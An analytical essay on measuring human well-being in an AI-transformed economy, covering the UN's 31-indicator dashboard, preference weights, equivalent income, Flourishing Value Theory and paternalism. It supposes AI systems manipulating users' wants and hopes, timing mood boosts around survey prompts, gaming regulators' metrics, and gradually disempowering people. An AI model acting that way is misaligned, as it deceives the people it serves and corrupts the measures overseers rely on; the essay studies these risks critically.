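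The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores. If every country scored between 4 and 7 on agency, a statistician might stretch that range to run from 0 to 10. B's lead on agency would then be 10 points instead of 3, and A would rank higher only if life satisfaction had a weight above 83%. The break-even weight also depends on the formula. It rises from 60% to 66% if the statistician combines the original scores with a geometric mean, as the Human Development Index does, instead of adding them.

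Floors can make very small differences decisive. With a floor of 5 on the second score, an economy scoring 9.5 and 4.9 would rank below one scoring 2 and 5, and a small survey error could decide the ranking. A penalty for each point below the floor is less abrupt. With weights of 70% and 30%, any penalty above half a point would put B ahead.

Averages can also hide people who are below a floor. B's score of 7 for agency could come from 80% of people at 8 and 20% at 3. The Alkire-Foster count would detect this, because it applies its minimums to each person.

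### The UN's 31 indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, contains the most prominent recent dashboard. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed the group at the request of member states, and the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired it. Of the dashboard's 31 indicators, 5 cover peace, human rights and the planet, 14 cover current well-being, 6 cover equity and 6 cover the resources that future well-being depends on. The indicators include life satisfaction, measured with the Cantril ladder, and the share of people who felt lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday".

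The group discusses AI mainly as a reason to look beyond GDP. It says AI could speed up productivity growth but could also bring mass unemployment and new weapons, and concludes that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic". It also expects AI to affect every area of its framework and to change how people define progress.

The dashboard would show some of the ways people could lose influence to AI systems and those who control them, but each relevant indicator misses something.

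| Indicator | What it would register | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour underutilisation | people who want work, or more of it, and can't get it | people who have stopped wanting a job |
| Young people not in work, education or training | school leavers shut out of first jobs | students who stay on because there are no jobs |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | concentrated ownership of AI companies | power that comes from running AI systems without owning them |
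| Loneliness | people who feel cut off | people who have replaced their friends with a companion app |
| Confidence in the civil service | distrust of automated government | trusted officials who approve whatever an AI system recommends |

No indicator on the dashboard covers whether people can take part in politics, whether they can challenge an automated decision, or how much of national income goes to workers. Suppose a government let AI systems set its budget and decide benefit claims, and paid everyone a generous dividend. Citizens would have lost most of their say in government, but household income, life satisfaction and satisfaction with public services could all rise, and the dashboard might show little wrong apart from the employment figures.

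One reason for the gap is that the dashboard includes only outcomes, while the group's framework lists "effective and inclusive governance" among the enablers of well-being. Leaving it out makes sense if political influence matters only for what it brings people, but in Nussbaum's list, control over one's political environment is itself part of a good life. Political caution may also explain the gap, since many people the group consulted warned it against politically sensitive indicators.

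Figures for several indicators also arrive two to four years late, so a dashboard published today could describe an economy from before most current AI products existed. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and about half have data on young people who are not in work or education.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, launched the report on 4 May 2026 with a web page, *Counting what counts*, that carries Guterres's endorsement. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommends that governments set up their own versions of the dashboard by 2027 and that the UN assess all countries every year from then on, but member states still have to negotiate global norms. The group acknowledges that earlier attempts to replace or supplement GDP had little political influence, partly because a single familiar number is so convenient.

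A dashboard of 31 indicators shows a clear overall change only when none of them conflict. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, the chance of all 31 moving in the same direction would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the true chance is higher, but conflicts are still normal. The group therefore recommends adding a few headline measures, but its members could not agree on any and left the work to a scientific committee that might be set up.

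They described two options. The first adjusts household income for inequality. In a simple version with a reference Gini coefficient of 0.4 (where 0 is perfect equality), a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.5 would score $20,000 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $16,700. The second, broader option also lowers the score for poor health, pollution or other failings, in proportion to how much people care about each. Nobody has yet estimated suitable weights for most of these.

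### Weights from people's own choices

The WELLBY avoids explicit weights because each respondent sums up her life in one number. Whoever builds an index with several dimensions must choose how to weight them. Equal weights are easy to explain, but the UN group calls them "essentially arbitrary".

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, took the weights from preferences. Their model is the way economists add up consumption. Rice and train journeys have no common unit, so statisticians weight each by its price, which reflects how much a little more of it is worth to the buyer. Health and freedom have no prices, so the researchers estimated the equivalent from hypothetical choices:

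change in well-being ≈ sum of (weight of each aspect × change in that aspect)

Researchers compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and gave about 4,600 Americans 30 choices each between two options that differed on two to six aspects. One option might be "much higher" on health, for example, and the other "somewhat higher" on freedom. A computer picked the aspects at random, which let the researchers estimate how strongly each one swayed people's answers.

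When people in this sample chose for themselves, their family's well-being came first, followed closely by health, security and living by one's values. Life satisfaction ranked 11th. When they voted on policies for the whole country, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power came first, and the UN dashboard has no direct indicator for this. Freedom of speech and political participation also ranked high, while GDP was far down the list.

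The weights depend on the role in which people answer. Freedom of choice ranked 9th when people made personal decisions but 2nd when they voted on policy. The weights also depend on who answers. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first among policy aims, while conservatives ranked it near the bottom, so an average would describe neither group. The sample was not nationally representative, so the rankings are more useful as evidence that the method is feasible than as weights for a government to adopt.

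The method's weights also hold only for small changes, because people usually care more about something as it becomes scarce. This limit matters for an economy transformed by AI, which may bring large changes. Suppose a person moves from B's scores to A's. If her weights in B were equal, her index falls from 6.5 to 6, and she is worse off, provided that each further point of agency she loses matters at least as much as the last. If her weights in B were 70% and 30%, her index rises from 6.3 to 6.8, but she could still be worse off, because the last point of agency she gave up might have mattered far more than the first.

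Equivalent income instead expresses a person's preferences as an amount of money. It is the income at which she would consider a life with the best possible level of everything else as good as the one she has. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey 2008) describes how to calculate it by adjusting ordinary income for what people would pay to change the other parts of their lives.

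Suppose the companion app's user earns £25,000 and has lost touch with her friends. If she would give up £5,000 a year to have them back, and everything else in her life is as good as it could be, her equivalent income is £20,000. A loner with the same salary and just as few friends might give up only £200 a year to have more, so his equivalent income would be £24,800. She counts as worse off on this measure because she cares more about having friends, even if they rate their lives equally.

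Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues stress in *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care* that respecting preferences in this way does not mean judging people by how satisfied they feel. Equivalent income would therefore still reflect what the dialysis patients had lost, even though their moods had recovered, which is an advantage over measures of feeling.

*Does going beyond income make a difference* applies the idea in Europe, combining income with health, unemployment, housing quality, crime and environmental quality. Decancq and Schokkaert found that including other dimensions and giving weight to inequality produced a very different picture of how well-being had grown. In *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ*, Burone and Decancq (2023) find people's trade-offs by asking them to choose between their actual life and a series of hypothetical ones. An interviewer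 could offer the app's user her friends back for £4,000 a year, then raise the price if she accepts or lower it if she refuses, until her trade-off is known precisely enough. The method also allows for people who cannot rank some lives.

### When AI has shaped the trade-offs

After another year with the app, its user might be willing to give up only £500 to have her friends back. Her equivalent income would then rise from £20,000 to £24,500, although she is as friendless as before. Equivalent income is robust to changes in her mood, but it still depends on what she wants, so the problem with manufactured preferences returns through the weights.

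The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Suppose people in A have grown used to automated decisions and now give agency a weight of 30%, while people in B give it 50%. A's residents then rate A above B, 6.8 to 6.3, and B's residents rate B above A, 6.5 to 6. Averaging their weights produces a tie at 6.4. Asking more people would not help, because the populations disagree about the weights as a result of living in different economies.

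Benjamin and colleagues want governments to re-estimate weights regularly, as they do with prices. The new weights would reflect what people have learned from living with AI, but also whatever AI systems had trained them to want. A statistics office could record people's trade-offs now, keep those weights, and later publish results under both the old and new sets. The change in weights matters only if the two sets lead to different conclusions, and readers could then at least see that the reported progress depends on people having come to care less about something.

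Weights set by experts would not change with the public's tastes, but the experts would have to decide how much other people's freedom is worth. Benjamin and colleagues reject this as paternalistic. The UN group warns that the results also depend on how organisers frame the questions and whom they consult, which is true of public consultation too.

Democratic weights have a better claim to authority. A citizens' assembly could hear from people whose benefits an automated system had stopped, while a survey respondent chooses between "slightly" and "somewhat" higher agency without hearing from them. But an assembly takes time and money, and a contented majority might set a low weight on agency for everyone, including the minority whom automated decisions harm. The assembly's members would also bring whatever preferences AI had already given them. Floors are most useful here because they let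 a majority decide how to trade satisfaction against agency but prevent it from trading away all of a minority's agency.

### Flourishing Value Theory

The fullest proposal along these lines for an economy with artificial general intelligence is Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory. It defines the value of a product, firm or policy as the lasting difference it makes to people's and communities' capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The main result is a profile covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Decision-makers may add the dimensions up for a particular choice, but only after stating their weights, and only among options that breach none of the floors:

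- **Basic flourishing:** health, material security and protection from severe isolation or distress.
- **Agency:** freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, a way to leave and the right to appeal to a human.
- **Distribution:** no severe harm to a minority in exchange for small gains to many others.
- **Planet:** no damage to natural systems that money cannot repair.

Ruan's conditions for agency are stricter than the floor. People should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, remain free to change their goals, and help govern the systems that structure their choices. The companion app would probably fail for manipulating its users, however satisfied they are with their lives. Economy A might fail the last condition even if every resident had once voted for it, because residents would need a continuing say.

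Ruan also insists on judging an AI system together with the institutions around it. Two firms might use identical systems to halve the working hours needed for each unit of output. One dismisses staff and gives the gains to shareholders, while the other shortens the working week and shares its profits. The firms could score equally on productivity, but their effects on people's security, friendships and control over their time would be very different.

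The theory has no formula or calibration, and Ruan leaves both to later work. It has no thresholds for how much isolation is severe or how easy leaving must be, so two regulators could apply it to the same product and reach opposite verdicts.

Its companion measure, Return on Flourishing, does have simple formulas. Ruan and colleagues define flourishing, F, as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1, and then calculate

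return on flourishing = (F afterwards − F before) ÷ resources invested

Suppose a £1 million AI project raises workers' financial well-being by 1 point and lowers their relational well-being by 0.5. With equal weights, F rises by (1 − 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.08 points. With weights of 10% on financial and 40% on relational well-being, F falls by 0.1 points. Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the weights or tested the measure in a field trial, so neither result is better supported than the other.

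The formula also compares F before and after the project, while Ruan and colleagues' rules require a comparison with what would have happened without it. If F would have risen by the same 0.08 anyway, the true return is zero. Dividing by cost can also favour trivial projects. A gain of 0.01 points for £10,000 is a return of 1 point per £1 million, twice the return on a gain of 0.5 points for £1 million. The formula therefore ranks the smaller project higher, even if the organisation could afford the larger one and has to choose between them.

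Nothing in the formula stops a large gain in one dimension from hiding a collapse in another, so Ruan and colleagues add separate safeguards. An organisation should normally expand an AI project only if:

1. its overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise;
2. no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold;
3. no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods;
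5. no feasible alternative would do better.

They illustrate this with an invented firm that introduces generative AI across about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the safeguards, the firm would have to redesign the project, perhaps by giving workers job guarantees or a share of the gains, and measure it again.

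In this example, most of the protection comes from the safeguards, which require only the profile and the thresholds, not the total. A regulator could therefore start with a short list of floors and set the weights later. For the companion app, the regulator could test how long users take to cancel and whether they can export their records, and track how often they see their friends.

Floors can conflict, though. Suppose a remote district has no doctor, and an AI system could diagnose its residents, but nobody is available to hear appeals against its decisions. Using the system breaches the agency floor, and banning it may breach the health floor. Ruan suggests that floors could be absolute limits, vetoes, steep penalties or a strict order of priority. Absolute limits and vetoes would rule out both options. Penalties or an order of priority could settle the case, but only after someone decides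 how much a right of appeal matters compared with a diagnosis.

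## How AI could distort each measure

Weights and floors can only be as good as the scores they apply to, and AI could change those scores in two ways. The companion app might improve its user's mood, so that a survey correctly records more pleasant evenings. Or it might change only her answers, for example by reminding her to fill in the survey straight after a warm chat. Better data collection would correct the misleading answers. If her mood had in fact improved, better data would confirm that, but someone would still have to decide whether the improvement had made her life better.

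### Good feelings on demand

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that produces feelings directly. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware that you are there and convinced that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences from a large library.

Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives plugged into his experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They want contact with something deeper than a man-made reality. He did not object to using the machine for a short time.

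If the experience machine were bad only because people want real lives, a developer could solve the problem by making them stop wanting real lives. In a later version of the argument (1989), Nozick ruled this out by holding that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it".

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) describes a pill that involves no deception. He imagines being married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly remove these attachments and leave him wanting only things like casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. Suppose it would also make him feel better, rate his life more highly and satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime.

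| Standard | Experience machine | Arneson's pill |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility | gain | gain |
| Life satisfaction | gain | gain |
| Preference satisfaction | loss, because he wants real friends | gain over his lifetime, but a loss by his present preferences |
| Capability | loss, because he can do almost nothing outside the tank | no loss at first, because Sam is still there |
| Objective list | loss of friendship, knowledge and achievement | loss of close relationships, against more pleasure on lists that include it |

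A preference-based theory can count the pill as a loss if it gives weight only to preferences that will exist whatever he chooses. His love for Sam already exists, while his love of television will exist only if he takes the pill, so satisfying it can't compensate for what he gives up. For the app, this rule would favour the £5 figure. But it would also give no weight to a child's later love of novels when her parents decide whether to teach her to read.

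Another response is that his lives before and after the pill are too different to compare. That would mean nobody has reason to feel sorry for a friend who swallowed it by accident, which is hard to believe.

The good feelings in both thought experiments are real, but records of feelings can also become inaccurate when the feelings hardly change. Suppose the app's user spends two of her 16 waking hours in an unpleasant state and answers six randomly timed prompts a day. On average, 0.75 prompts a day arrive during unpleasant time. If an assistant on her phone could detect each prompt in advance and cheer her up for five minutes around it, her recorded U-index would fall from 12.5% to zero, even though her actual unpleasant time would fall by less than four minutes a day.

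### More satisfied with the same life

Each respondent sets the ends of the Cantril ladder herself, so an AI system could move her score by moving the ends. In a simple model,

score = 10 × (her life − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

Suppose someone rates the worst possible life at 0, her own at 60 and the best at 100, so her life satisfaction score is 6 out of 10. If an AI system persuades her that nothing above 80 is realistic for someone like her, her score rises to 7.5. At £13,000 per WELLBY, this counts as a benefit of £19,500 a year, although only her view of the best possible life has changed. A careers adviser who convinced her that she could reach 120 would lower her score to 5 and appear to have harmed her.

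An AI system could also influence whom she compares herself with. If it chooses most of what she reads about other people, it could show her mainly those who are struggling, or mainly those with better jobs and nicer kitchens.

Lower hopes and gloomier comparisons can make a person truly more satisfied, so anyone who thinks welfare is simply satisfaction has to accept this as a gain. A change in how she uses the rating scale is not, by itself, a gain on any theory of welfare. Calibration questions, which ask her to rate fictional lives, can help detect such a change, but they may miss lower hopes because she could rate those lives just as she always has. A regulator would also have to ask her what the best possible life for her would look like.

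### Rights that people can no longer use

People can keep their formal options but lose the attention, skill or confidence to use them. Suppose a woman has a right to appeal against an automated decision about her benefits. To use it, she must notice the mistake, explain it clearly and keep going when the first reply is unhelpful. If she has a 90% chance of managing each step, independently of the others, her chance of managing all three is 73%. If years of leaving such tasks to an assistant reduce each chance to 50%, she still has the same legal right but only a 12.5% chance of managing all three steps.

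Here the thing measured gets worse while the record stays the same, which is the reverse of the problem with satisfaction scores. Ruan cites the philosopher Avigail Ferdman's argument that such deskilling is a structural threat to flourishing. It is still unclear how much deskilling AI causes. Ruan observes that the studies showing large gains from AI at work cover narrow tasks over fairly short periods, so they can't show what happens to skills in the long run.

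Asking people how free they feel might not reveal the loss, because their answers can adapt just as preferences do. The woman may even feel freer than before, since her assistant usually does what she asks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which laws have become so complex that citizens cannot navigate them without AI. An assistant might then raise the woman's chance of a successful appeal to 95%, but she would have that chance only as long as the assistant was available, affordable and acting in her interest. Testing people with and without their assistants would show how much of their capability depends on AI.

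Heitzig and Potham's proposed power score could also miss the loss, because an AI system's actions can make its model of human behaviour out of date. If the model didn't reflect the woman's loss of persistence, the score would overstate her power, and the system would have no reason to help her regain it.

### Who writes the list

An objective list counts friendship as good for a user even if an app makes her indifferent to her friends. But a regulator needs data on friendships, and a developer can improve the data without improving the friendships. If a regulator judged an app by how often its users met their friends, the app could arrange a five-minute coffee every day.

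People also have to write the list and decide what each item means. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The experts who draft a list and the voters who approve it could all consult the same few models.

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, the economists Frey and Gallus (2013) point out that random influences on survey answers, such as the weather, cancel out in an average. An influence that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction remains in the average. Suppose 100 panel members each choose a weight for friendship, with independent errors of about 10 percentage points. Their average will typically be off by only 1 point. If they all use an assistant that pushes them 3 points in the same direction, whether or not anyone intended it, the average will be off by about 3 points,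 and adding more members won't help.

AI could also affect the list more slowly, through culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western view of individuality and freedom as central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If AI systems produce most of what the next generation reads and watches, they will influence which goods people think obviously belong on the list.

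### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, holds that a good proxy for a goal stops being one once it becomes a target. This can happen even if no one cheats. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019) applies the law to indicators based on a single survey question, which seem to give income and consumption less weight than people would.

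Suppose people care equally about mood and income, but an index weights mood at 80% and income at 20%. The index works well as long as mood and income rise and fall together. But a government that targets the index has a reason to adopt a policy that raises mood by 1 point and lowers income by 2 points. The policy raises the index by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, even though people are worse off by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 according to their own weights.

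Frey and Gallus worry more about cheating. They argue that once a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, the index "can no longer be trusted". Some citizens will answer strategically. For example, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government can understate her happiness without consequence, because nobody can check.

The government could also change the order of the questions, leave out prisoners, discard very low scores as insincere, or follow up only with the non-respondents who are likely to be happy. If none of this worked, it could announce a different headline measure, such as the U-index.

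AI would make selective follow-up much easier, because a model could predict people's answers from their other data. Suppose 10,000 people receive a survey and the 5,000 who reply average 7. Of those who don't reply, half would answer 8 and half would answer 5. Following up with everyone would give an average of 6.75. Following up only with those predicted to answer 8 would give 7.33, even though every answer would be honest.

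People have already tried to distort survey answers with methods cruder than AI. According to a newspaper report retold by the Chinese blogger Guo Yukuan, village governments in Shiqiao, a town in Nanjing, gave residents a booklet of sample answers to a survey of living standards. One question asked residents to rate their happiness from 0 to 100, and the booklet supplied the answer. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* describes a similar answer sheet from Gaochun, a nearby county.

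In 2015, the Dubai police sent residents a text message asking whether they were happy in Dubai. According to The Independent, they received more than 200,000 replies on the first day, and 84% of respondents said they were happy. The police chief also said that his officers would phone a random selection of the unhappy respondents to ask why, which gave anyone who had heard this a good reason to answer "happy".

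Respondents may also have their own reasons to want a high score. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reported that a lecturer at Kingston University had told students to mark their university generously in Britain's National Student Survey. She warned that employers would not want graduates of a university at the bottom of the league tables. The university expressed regret and called this an isolated incident in its *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008). In 2012, Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, described in *Flaws exposed in National Student Survey* how someone could automate the impersonation of whole departments. A language model could now also write different opinions for each fake student.

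Figures that don't depend on feelings can be distorted too. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how their regulations affected companies. Stevenson explains in *Out of Business* that the Bank scrapped the index after an outside investigation into irregularities, and that China had been due to fall from 78th to 85th place in 2018. According to an LSE blog, the investigators also strongly criticised the conduct of one of the index's founders in compiling a later edition.

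These cases make the warning about happiness figures credible, but none of them shows a national statistical office falsifying life satisfaction data. Frey and Gallus's examples of official manipulation concern budgets, unemployment and Argentine inflation. Their claim that a targeted index can't be trusted at all therefore goes beyond the evidence, though the evidence is a good reason not to target one.

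One recommendation is to publish many indicators, because politicians would find it hard to manipulate them all. That is sensible, but a long list also gives a government more figures to choose from when it wants to report good news, so it should have to name its headline measures in advance.

### When institutions stop needing people

Measures could also become misleading without anyone manipulating them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. States pay for schools because they need skilled workers and taxpayers. Rulers avoid angering the public because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI takes over most of the work that people do for these institutions, those pressures weaken.

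Losses in one area can then spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can lobby for laws that make replacement easier. If the state supports the displaced workers with taxes on AI profits, they depend on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway shows that oil wealth need not have this effect, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

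*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption could fail if, for instance, mass unemployment provoked a political backlash well before voters had lost their influence.

If the process continued, some measures would give warning much earlier than others. GDP might never fall, since AI systems could keep producing and trading with each other. Consumer surplus would hold up as long as people had money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified path in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so income figures would look good until quite late.

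Mood might be the last measure to fall. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that virtual entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states could stay cheap even if land, energy and other necessities became unaffordable. Life satisfaction is harder to predict. Losing a job lowers it sharply, so it could fall early. But if people received comfortable incomes and stopped expecting to work, it might recover while their influence continued to shrink.

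When a measure of capabilities would start to fall depends on what statisticians count. The share of appeals or public consultations that change a decision might fall years before any change in the right to vote, which could survive throughout. On an objective list, achievement would probably decline before health, because people could lose skilled work long before they lost medical care.

The earliest signs would probably come from the indicators of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose. These include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital) and the complexity of legislation. None of them measures welfare. A firm that delegates more decisions to AI may, for example, serve its customers better. But the indicators are worth collecting because by the time people felt worse off, they might have lost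 the power to do anything about it.

Kulveit and colleagues also admit that there are few external reference points for judging whether a whole society still serves its members. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences, and they recognise that culture shapes those preferences. By that definition, a society could become better aligned by teaching people to want less.

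### What the safeguards cost

Behavioural and health records offer a check on what people report. Frey and Gallus note that people with high life satisfaction tend to start more social contacts, have fewer problems at work and live longer. If reported satisfaction rose in a city of chatbot users and none of these improved, there would be reason to doubt the rise. But collecting such records on a large scale would require a lot of surveillance, and some, such as mortality figures, change too slowly to be useful for judging an app.

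Comparing people who use an AI system with people who haven't used it can reveal changes in wants and standards as well as in scores. But the comparison group may miss out on something useful, and non-users become harder to find as a product spreads. Statistical offices should therefore record people's hopes, skills and friendships before nearly everyone has an AI companion.

Calibration questions take only a few minutes of survey time, but a developer who knew them could coach its users.

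A regulator could make coaching harder by keeping its measures secret from developers. But outsiders could not check whether the measures were fair, and a regulator that can ban products on secret grounds has too much power. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because developers can learn something about the measures from every verdict. Ten pass-or-fail results could in principle distinguish between 1,024 possible versions of a hidden test. Drawing questions from a large pool and publishing each set after use would be a reasonable compromise.

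Independent collection means that neither the developer nor any minister whose record depends on the results controls the survey. This is expensive, especially if interviewers visit people at home. It also limits how much money a statistical office can save by using AI. If the office used the developer's model to conduct interviews or classify the answers, it would be relying on the product it was meant to judge. A rival company's model would be better, but might have learned the same biases from similar training data.

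The table matches these safeguards to the measures they protect.

| Measure | Route of distortion | Sign to watch for | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary feelings | AI produces good moods directly, or just before a survey prompt | Mood improves while sleep, health or friendships get worse | Prompts the system cannot detect, alongside health and time-use records |
| Life satisfaction | AI lowers people's hopes, changes their comparisons or alters their scale use | Scores rise while people's idea of the best possible life shrinks | Calibration questions, questions about hopes and an unexposed comparison group |
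| Capabilities | Rights remain, but people lose the attention, skill or confidence to use them | Few people appeal or leave, and those who try fail without an assistant | Practical tests with and without the assistant |
| Objective lists | Developers improve the data alone, or the same AI advice influences everyone who writes the list | Contacts become more frequent but shorter, or experts' drafts start to look alike | Measures withheld until after use, and panels that deliberate without AI |
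| Official well-being index | Respondents answer strategically, or officials coach them and select the data | Scores shift with the party in power, or the headline measure keeps changing | Independent collection, with methods and headline measures fixed in advance |

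## The charge of paternalism and the replies to it

Better surveys could help a regulator learn how the companion app's user is doing, but they can't settle what the regulator would be justified in doing in response. Suppose an undistorted survey shows that she is lonelier than she was a year ago, yet she still wants to pay £40 a month for the app. If the regulator takes it away for her own good, it overrides her judgment about her own life. Many economists still define welfare as preference satisfaction largely because this seems to avoid such paternalism.

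Interference counts as paternalism only if it is meant to benefit the person interfered with. A developer that tunes an app to build attachment for the sake of revenue is therefore not acting paternalistically.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin notes that some paternalistic rules restrict people other than those they protect. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Most rules for AI products would likewise restrict firms to protect users. Such rules are easier to defend than rules that restrict users directly, because a firm's claim to shape its customers' wants is weaker than a customer's claim to run her own life. But a rule aimed at firms can still deprive a user of a product she wanted.

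### Correcting means and replacing ends

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. The bystander is correcting his mistake about means. If she held him back because she disapproved of a friend he was going to visit, she would be replacing his ends with her own.

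Interference can also work by coercion, which removes an option or punishes people for taking it, or by steering, which changes what they notice, believe or find easy. For a user who says she wants to be less lonely, the combinations look like this:

| | Correcting her means | Replacing her ends |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Show her evidence that the app did not make similar people less lonely | Fill her phone with pictures of dinner parties until she stops enjoying evenings alone |
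| Coercion | Block the app until she has read the evidence | Ban it for anyone who prefers it to human company |

Steering can interfere with a person more deeply than a short block would. The dinner-party pictures leave every choice open, but she may never learn why her wants changed.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (changes in how choices are presented, such as a new default), tried to limit steering to the means people use to pursue their own ends. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2017) argues that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had stuck to either. The phrase can refer to a judgement people actually make, such as a New Year's resolution to see friends every Friday, or to the judgement they would make with full information and perfect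 self-control. Reminding someone of a resolution she made helps her with her own aim, but an official who merely infers that she would have made it is close to supplying the aim himself.

### From a verdict to an intervention

A welfare standard ranks states of the world, and using one does not by itself override anyone's choices. A doctor can believe that a patient would be better off without cigarettes while accepting her refusal to give them up. Similarly, a regulator that wants to take an app away from someone has to show more than that she is worse off with it. It also has to show that the intervention would work, that it would do more good than harm, and that the regulator is entitled to make the decision.

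The second step alone can rule out a ban, even if the calculation gives no weight to freedom. Suppose the app lowers the life satisfaction of 20% of its users by 0.5 points and raises that of the other 80% by 0.1. The average effect is −0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02, so a ban would gain 0.02 points per user. A warning that led half of the harmed users, and nobody else, to leave would gain 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 points per user, more than twice as much.

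With different numbers, though, the ban could be better for welfare. A regulator who thinks people have rights against interference could accept that conclusion and still reject the ban. One who thinks only welfare matters would not have that reason to reject it, so for them a judgment about welfare comes much closer to settling what to do.

### When happiness is the only goal

Measures of feeling and life satisfaction look like the least paternalistic alternatives, because people supply the scores. The app's user herself reports that her evenings are miserable. Life satisfaction measures also let her decide what to count, so she can include her religion, her novel or her fish tank.

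A person who answers a wellbeing survey reports only how she is doing, and she may be aiming at something else, as some people in the survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues knowingly were. A daughter who gives up her job to nurse her father may know that she will be tired and dissatisfied for years. An official who treats happiness as the whole of welfare has to say that the daughter has chosen badly, even if she has made no mistake about the facts.

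The economist Richard Layard is the best-known advocate of happiness as the goal of public policy. *Just don't call it paternalism*, a review of his 2005 book in Prospect, argues that he stopped short of where his argument led. The reviewer asks why Layard would ban only advertising to children under 12 if advertising damages happiness by driving an arms race of consumer spending, and why the state should stay out of adults' relationships if a stable family life matters so much. Layard could value freedom only as far as it serves happiness, so the reviewer saw his reluctance to intrude as a leftover from a different philosophy.

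Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, answer a related objection in a way that also applies here. They discuss whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Counting lives seems to favour pushing him, but they ask how millions of people would feel about their lives if such acts became acceptable. They conclude that a society needs rules and legal rights, especially for minorities, because these make people's lives go better. By the same reasoning, people would probably be miserable under a state that inspected their marriages.

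This defence of liberty is reasonable in a society where people resent being managed, but it would fail if they stopped resenting it. Layard and De Neve deny that legal rights reflect prior natural rights, and the only natural right they accept is that each person's feelings count equally. They also reject Mill's view that some pleasures are better in kind, because they judge a society by how happy people are "irrespective of how they became so". If a pleasant AI assistant made intrusion feel like help, they would lose their main reason for opposing it.

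Some defenders of a welfare standard answer the charge of paternalism by challenging critics to propose an alternative that governments can use. This is fair, because many capability and objective-list theories still lack weights and thresholds. But being easier to apply doesn't give a standard more authority over someone who rejects its goal.

### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen thinks Layard's approach is "all Bentham and no Mill". Philosophy for Life's *Sen on Layard* quotes an interview in which he says that statistics of pleasure miss many aspects of freedom. He gives the example of two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. People in Kerala are healthier but also worry more about their health, so a survey of those worries would wrongly rank Bihar as healthier.

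Layard turned the charge of paternalism against Sen. He argued that if we cannot justify a policy by how people feel, we risk imposing our own idea of what is good for them. Sen usually describes capabilities as freedoms to lead lives that people "have reason to value", and somebody must decide which lives those are.

Sugden developed this objection more fully by comparing Sen with Mill. Both think that freedom is part of well-being and accept that desires can adapt to bad circumstances. Sen responds by valuing the freedom to choose what a person has reason to desire, and relies on democratic discussion to judge what that is. Mill, as Sugden reads him, values a person's freedom to act on their own desires, whatever they are, provided that rights and resources are fairly distributed to begin with. Under Sen's approach, for example, if a citizens' assembly decided that nobody has reason to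 value an evening with a chatbot, a capability index would record no loss when the government closed the service, and the assembly would not have had to overrule anyone openly.

Sen replies that the reasons must be people's own. A person should examine her values and be able to defend them, and public discussion helps her do this by exposing her to other views and correcting local prejudices. He refuses to fix a list of capabilities for the same reason. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, even deny that he wants capability to be the measure of justice. On their interpretation, he introduced it to argue against judging societies by welfare alone, and his idea of justice requires people to take part in defining their own welfare.

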